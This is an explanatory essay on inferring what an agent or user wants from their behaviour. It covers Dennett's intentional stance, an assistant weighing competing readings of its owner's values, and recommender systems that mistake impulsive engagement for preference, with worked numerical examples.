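The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute preferences to an agent without locating them inside it. An observer who takes what he called the *intentional stance* treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On this view, an agent has preferences to the extent that this method predicts its behaviour well. People constantly use the method on one another with great success, and it also works on chess programs whose internals the opponent has never seen.

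Dennett's view gives a reason to prefer the greedy reading of the two doors to the one in which the agent dislikes the step. The greedy reading keeps predicting the agent's choices when the later item improves, while the other needs a new number for the dislike. However, the greedy agent is rational only about what is in front of it. An observer can better predict its failure to wait from Dennett's *design stance*, which predicts a thing's behaviour from how it is built to work.

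The intentional stance also excludes the reversed reading, in which the agent always gets the opposite of what it wants, because such an agent isn't rational. This is a normative assumption, though almost everyone accepts it. Where several interpretations predict equally well, Dennett allowed that there may be no further fact about which is right. That is a reasonable attitude for someone predicting the agent, but an assistant acting for the agent still has to choose what to do.

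### Acting for the agent at the first door

Suppose an assistant must act for the agent at the first door and can only take the early item or wait. It considers two readings, in which the agent either is greedy and values the later item at 3 or plans perfectly and values it at 1. In both readings, the assistant gives a step of delay a weight of 0.9, which for the greedy agent is a regularisation.

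On the first reading, waiting gains 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. On the second, it loses 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. If the first reading has probability p, waiting is better when

0.7p > 1.1(1 − p),

or when p is above 1.1/1.8, about 0.61. The agent's record at this door can't raise or lower p, because both readings predict that it takes the 2 every time.

The calculation subtracts a loss under one reading from a gain under the other, so it assumes that a unit of value means the same in both. Nothing in the agent's choices supports this assumption, because multiplying every reward in one reading by a positive number moves the threshold without changing the choices that reading predicts. The table leaves the greedy reading unchanged and rescales the other to match it in three different ways.

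| What the two readings have in common | Gain from waiting if greedy | Loss from waiting if tastes differ | Wait if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early item worth 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| Favourite item worth 3 | 0.7 | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Later item worth 3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.83 |

An assistant that is 75 per cent sure of the greedy reading should wait according to the first two rows but take the 2 according to the third. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare the welfare of different people, and here it arises for a single owner whose values are uncertain. Asking the owner to rate each outcome from 1 to 7 wouldn't solve it because, as Bernheim notes, such scales have no units, so people may decide anew each time what the numbers mean. For example, patients with a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse the operation.

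If somebody can put both items behind one door just once, the assistant doesn't need a common scale. The greedy agent would take the later item, and the agent with different tastes would take the early one. Either result leaves only one reading, so the assistant can compare waiting with taking under that reading alone. The agent loses almost nothing in the test, since it gets the item it prefers. On the first row's scale, an assistant that starts at even odds expects to gain 0.35 from learning which reading is correct before it acts. With a softmax agent, the test would need several offers, because at a temperature of 1 each choice shifts the odds between the readings by a factor of only about 2.7.

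The test doesn't separate the greedy agent from an impatient one with γ = 0.5, which loses 0.5 by waiting at the first door. If these are the only two readings, the assistant should wait when the greedy one has a probability above 0.42. The assistant can tell them apart by raising the later item's value, as before.

### Clicks and second thoughts

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, make decisions like the assistant's billions of times a day. Most learn from clicks, viewing time and other behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping somebody will move the bowl.

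Their model gives each user an impulsive process, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective one, which looks ahead. Suppose each item is worth 1.5 to the user while they are interested, and the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere. If they stay interested for ten items on average and then leave, a visit brings them a net 5. Now suppose the content becomes harder to put down, so that once they have had enough, they still go on to another item on impulse 80 per cent of the time. They watch four more items on average, each at a net loss of 1, and the visit brings them a net 1. Better content that held their interest for 14 items on average would have brought them a net 7. The platform records an average visit of 14 items in both cases.

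If the impulse takes over more than five times in six, the average visit does the user more harm than good, and a user who foresees this quits. A platform that keeps raising engagement in this way would see steady growth and then sudden departures. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from reading behaviour as preference.

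They treat the reflective process as the source of the user's actual preferences. Infante and colleagues would question this, because slow, deliberate thinking may have evolved to support quick reactions and may have no complete ranking of its own. Even so, people's considered answers differ from their clicks. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to their own liking. These feeds overlapped less with an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did. The participants said they preferred high-quality sources, but they did not engage with those sources more. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that behavioural data over-represent fast reactions because these are more frequent and easier to predict. Recommendations trained on these data then provoke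 more of the same reactions, which become the next round of training data.

One remedy is to model impulse separately. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives every item an enrichment u and a temptation v. A user chooses the option with the highest λu + (1 − λ)v, and ratings follow the same formula with a larger λ, because people reflect more when they rate. The table uses illustrative values of λ, 0.3 for choices and 0.8 for ratings.

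| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Short clip | 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Something off the platform | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

If a platform shows everything, the user watches the clip, for an enrichment of 3. If it recommends only the documentary, the user leaves for something worth 1. If it recommends only the drama, the user gets 6. One of the paper's three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. In simulations and on MovieLens film ratings, Anwar and colleagues' method beat both a recommender that took choices at face value and one that considered only enrichment.

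The method has to assume that ratings lean further towards enrichment than choices do. Without this assumption, an analyst could swap the names "enrichment" and "temptation", replace each λ with 1 − λ, and fit the choices and ratings equally well. The assumption is a plausible normative one, but the data can't confirm it.

Other platforms ask users what interests them. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules classed a video as matching a viewer's interests, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised that to 63.2 per cent. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent. Both rose, so the test doesn't show what Meta would do if they conflicted.

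The choice of survey question matters as well. In *Retentive Relevance*, another study from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers shared little information with engagement signals, and adding them to a model raised its accuracy in predicting next-day visits from 78 to 83 per cent. Asking whether the video had been worth the viewer's time didn't improve the predictions. A company that selects questions by how well they predict return visits would therefore drop the question about worthwhile time, which is the closer of the two to what a reflective user might care about. Someone who expects to give in to temptation tomorrow can truthfully answer "very likely" to the question about returning. Bakhshi and colleagues also caution that their 14-day experiment doesn't establish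 longer-run value to users.

Stated preferences also have faults. Bernheim warns that people are tempted to give answers that reflect well on their character, which could explain some of the enthusiasm for high-quality news. He recommends using stated preferences to predict what people would choose if they understood the consequences, rather than to measure well-being directly.

A platform can also let people compare whole feeds, which comes closer to offering both options on equal terms. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who had described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48 per cent of the time, and the baseline 29 per cent of the time. A group that used a structured manual method instead showed no reliable preference. Each comparison still reflects one moment and one mood, so a platform could ask users tonight which feed they want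 tomorrow, and ask again when tomorrow's first video is on the screen. If the answers agree, even Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule can use them to rank the feeds. If they differ, the rule gives no ranking, and the platform still has to choose which feed to show.
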